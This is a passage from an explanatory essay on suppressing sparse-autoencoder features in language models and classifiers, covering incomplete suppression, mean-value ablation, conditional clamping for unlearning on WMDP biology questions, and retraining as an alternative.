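Suppressing a single feature may barely change a model's output. In Farrell and colleagues' experiment, zeroing the adaptation feature had no visible effect, presumably because the model could get the answer in other ways. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing single features where they fired most strongly hardly changed an image classifier's outputs, apparently because the evidence was spread over many features and parts of the image.

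Feature absorption can also make suppression incomplete. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), other features carry the concept in three cases out of ten, so zeroing its main feature would not remove it in those cases. Self-repair can also restore an influence after it has been suppressed.

One can test the premise by changing the concept in the input after suppression. For the profession classifier, this means swapping "he" and "she" in each biography and checking that the answer stays the same. Higher accuracy isn't enough to confirm the premise. In the decimals experiment, accuracy rose, but nobody has shown that verse order affected the answers before suppression, or that it stopped affecting them afterwards.

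### Narrow classifiers and general models

All four premises can hold for a narrow classifier, such as the biography classifier that Marks and colleagues used for SHIFT. Many of its features were easy to interpret, gender had no bearing on the right answer, and the classifier had no other job that removing features could harm. The researchers could also check on balanced data that gender's influence was largely gone.

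The aircraft result shows that suppression can fail even on a narrow task. A narrow task makes the claim about other functions easier to support, but a classifier can still spread an unwanted influence across more features than were removed.

In a general model, the hardest premise to support is usually that the feature has no other needed function. Nobody can list everything people will ask, and features that several tasks share are the ones likely to have incomplete labels. A label that seems irrelevant to the task is some evidence against suppression, because the feature may do a general job that the label doesn't mention.

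For the 500 "Bible verses" neurons, the only secure premise is that scripture ought not to influence a comparison of decimals.

### Acting on a measured gain

One could object that these demands are too strict. Developers often fine-tune models without knowing which internal variables change, and judge the result by the model's behavior. If suppression makes a model more accurate and thorough tests find no harm, refusing to use it because nobody can explain the neurons seems to hold it to a stricter standard than fine-tuning.

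Anthropic found that amplifying a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered several kinds of bias, including age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. A developer could reasonably find that useful before anyone knew exactly what the feature does. Understanding the feature wouldn't guarantee a good outcome either, because a correct account of one mechanism may not cover the others.

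But accepting the argument changes where the justification comes from. If nobody knows what the neurons do, the name "Bible verses" provides no extra reason to expect the change to be safe, and the measurements have to carry all the weight. At a minimum, they should meet these conditions:

- The gain appears on questions that played no part in choosing the features, and in versions of the task where a simple bias would give the wrong answer. For decimals, this includes pairs such as 9.2 and 9.85.
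- It is larger than the gain from suppressing matched controls.
- Tests cover neighbouring tasks, general ability, written replies and deliberately difficult prompts, with a limit on acceptable damage fixed in advance.
- Simpler remedies do worse. In Anthropic's preliminary comparison, changing the prompt was about as effective and as specific as steering.
- The developers limit the change to the uses they have tested, keep checking real outputs, and can switch it off.

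The amount of testing should depend on how much harm an error could do. A modest set of checks is enough for a demonstration that compares decimals. But if a model answers medical questions, an unexplained gain of a few points may not justify an unknown risk in rare cases.

### Average values instead of zero

Suppression, like ablation, can use a feature's average value instead of zero. Suppose the feature's activation has an average μ and a standard deviation σ. Then

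average squared change from zeroing = μ² + σ²

average squared change from using the average = σ²

With μ = 3 and σ = 1, these are 10 and 1. Later layers still receive the usual constant part and lose only the variation around it.

Setting a typical SAE feature to its average has almost no advantage over setting it to zero. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens with an activation of 5, its average is 0.05. Using the average removes 4.95 instead of 5 where the feature fires, and adds 0.05 everywhere else. Average values are therefore more useful for neurons and dense features.

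Setting a feature to its average value removes the information it carries to later layers, just as setting it to zero does. A feature that tracks the distance from the start of a sentence no longer indicates that distance once it is fixed at either value. Rescaling the feature instead, for example by halving it, keeps some of the information but also some of the unwanted influence. Anthropic listed rescaling among the methods it had yet to try.

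### Suppression only in chosen contexts

Another way to limit damage is to intervene only when it seems necessary. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko et al., 2025) tested two versions of this on Gemma-2-2B. Clamp Prime pushed hazardous-biology features far below zero, but only where they rose above a small threshold. Refusal Clamp changed a separate feature, labeled as related to refusal, when any of the chosen features was active.

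| Method | WMDP biology questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU (fine-tuning) | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Both versions came closer than RMU to the 25% expected from guessing, but they did more harm to performance on other questions. With Refusal Clamp, the model answered about 26 fewer correctly out of 725 questions on history, geography, ageing and computer science, so the condition didn't confine the effect to hazardous biology.

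Refusal Clamp sets the "refusal" feature to a large negative value, which should make refusals less likely if the label describes the feature's effect. The lower score may instead come from disrupting the model whenever the topic appears. In a small test with adversarial prompts, the modified model produced gibberish, which fits this explanation.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes newer systems that also use the input to determine whether to intervene. It warns that better results from a system with several parts do not necessarily come from better features. They may come from the rule for when to intervene.

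One can also restrict suppression to certain tokens. Anthropic steered on both the user's question and the model's reply, and suggested that steering only on the reply might be more precise. This would leave the model's processing of the question unchanged. It could easily fail for decimal comparisons, because the model may compute the wrong order while processing the numbers in the question.

For the decimals, a condition would have to trigger suppression on numerical comparisons but not on questions about verses or software versions. If a developer can build a detector that does this reliably, it would be simpler to send the comparisons to a calculator.

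### Retraining on better data

Retraining addresses the behaviour without anyone having to identify the right feature. If a classifier uses gender because all the nurses in its training data are women, adding male nurses makes gender a worse predictor. The model can then learn not to rely on its gender features for this task while keeping them for other purposes.

Fine-tuning also has side effects, and it is harder to inspect or undo than a list of suppressed features. *SteeringSafety* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models less fair and less safe. Fine-tuning therefore needs the same off-target tests as suppression. Some newer methods in the survey combine the two approaches by using SAE features to guide parameter changes.

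Retraining has a clear advantage for decimals because a short program can generate any number of comparisons with correct answers. Fine-tuning also worked well on the mixed-notation comparisons that Yuchi and colleagues studied. Suppression is more useful when nobody can supply correct answers for the cases that matter, but it is also harder to check whether it worked in those cases.
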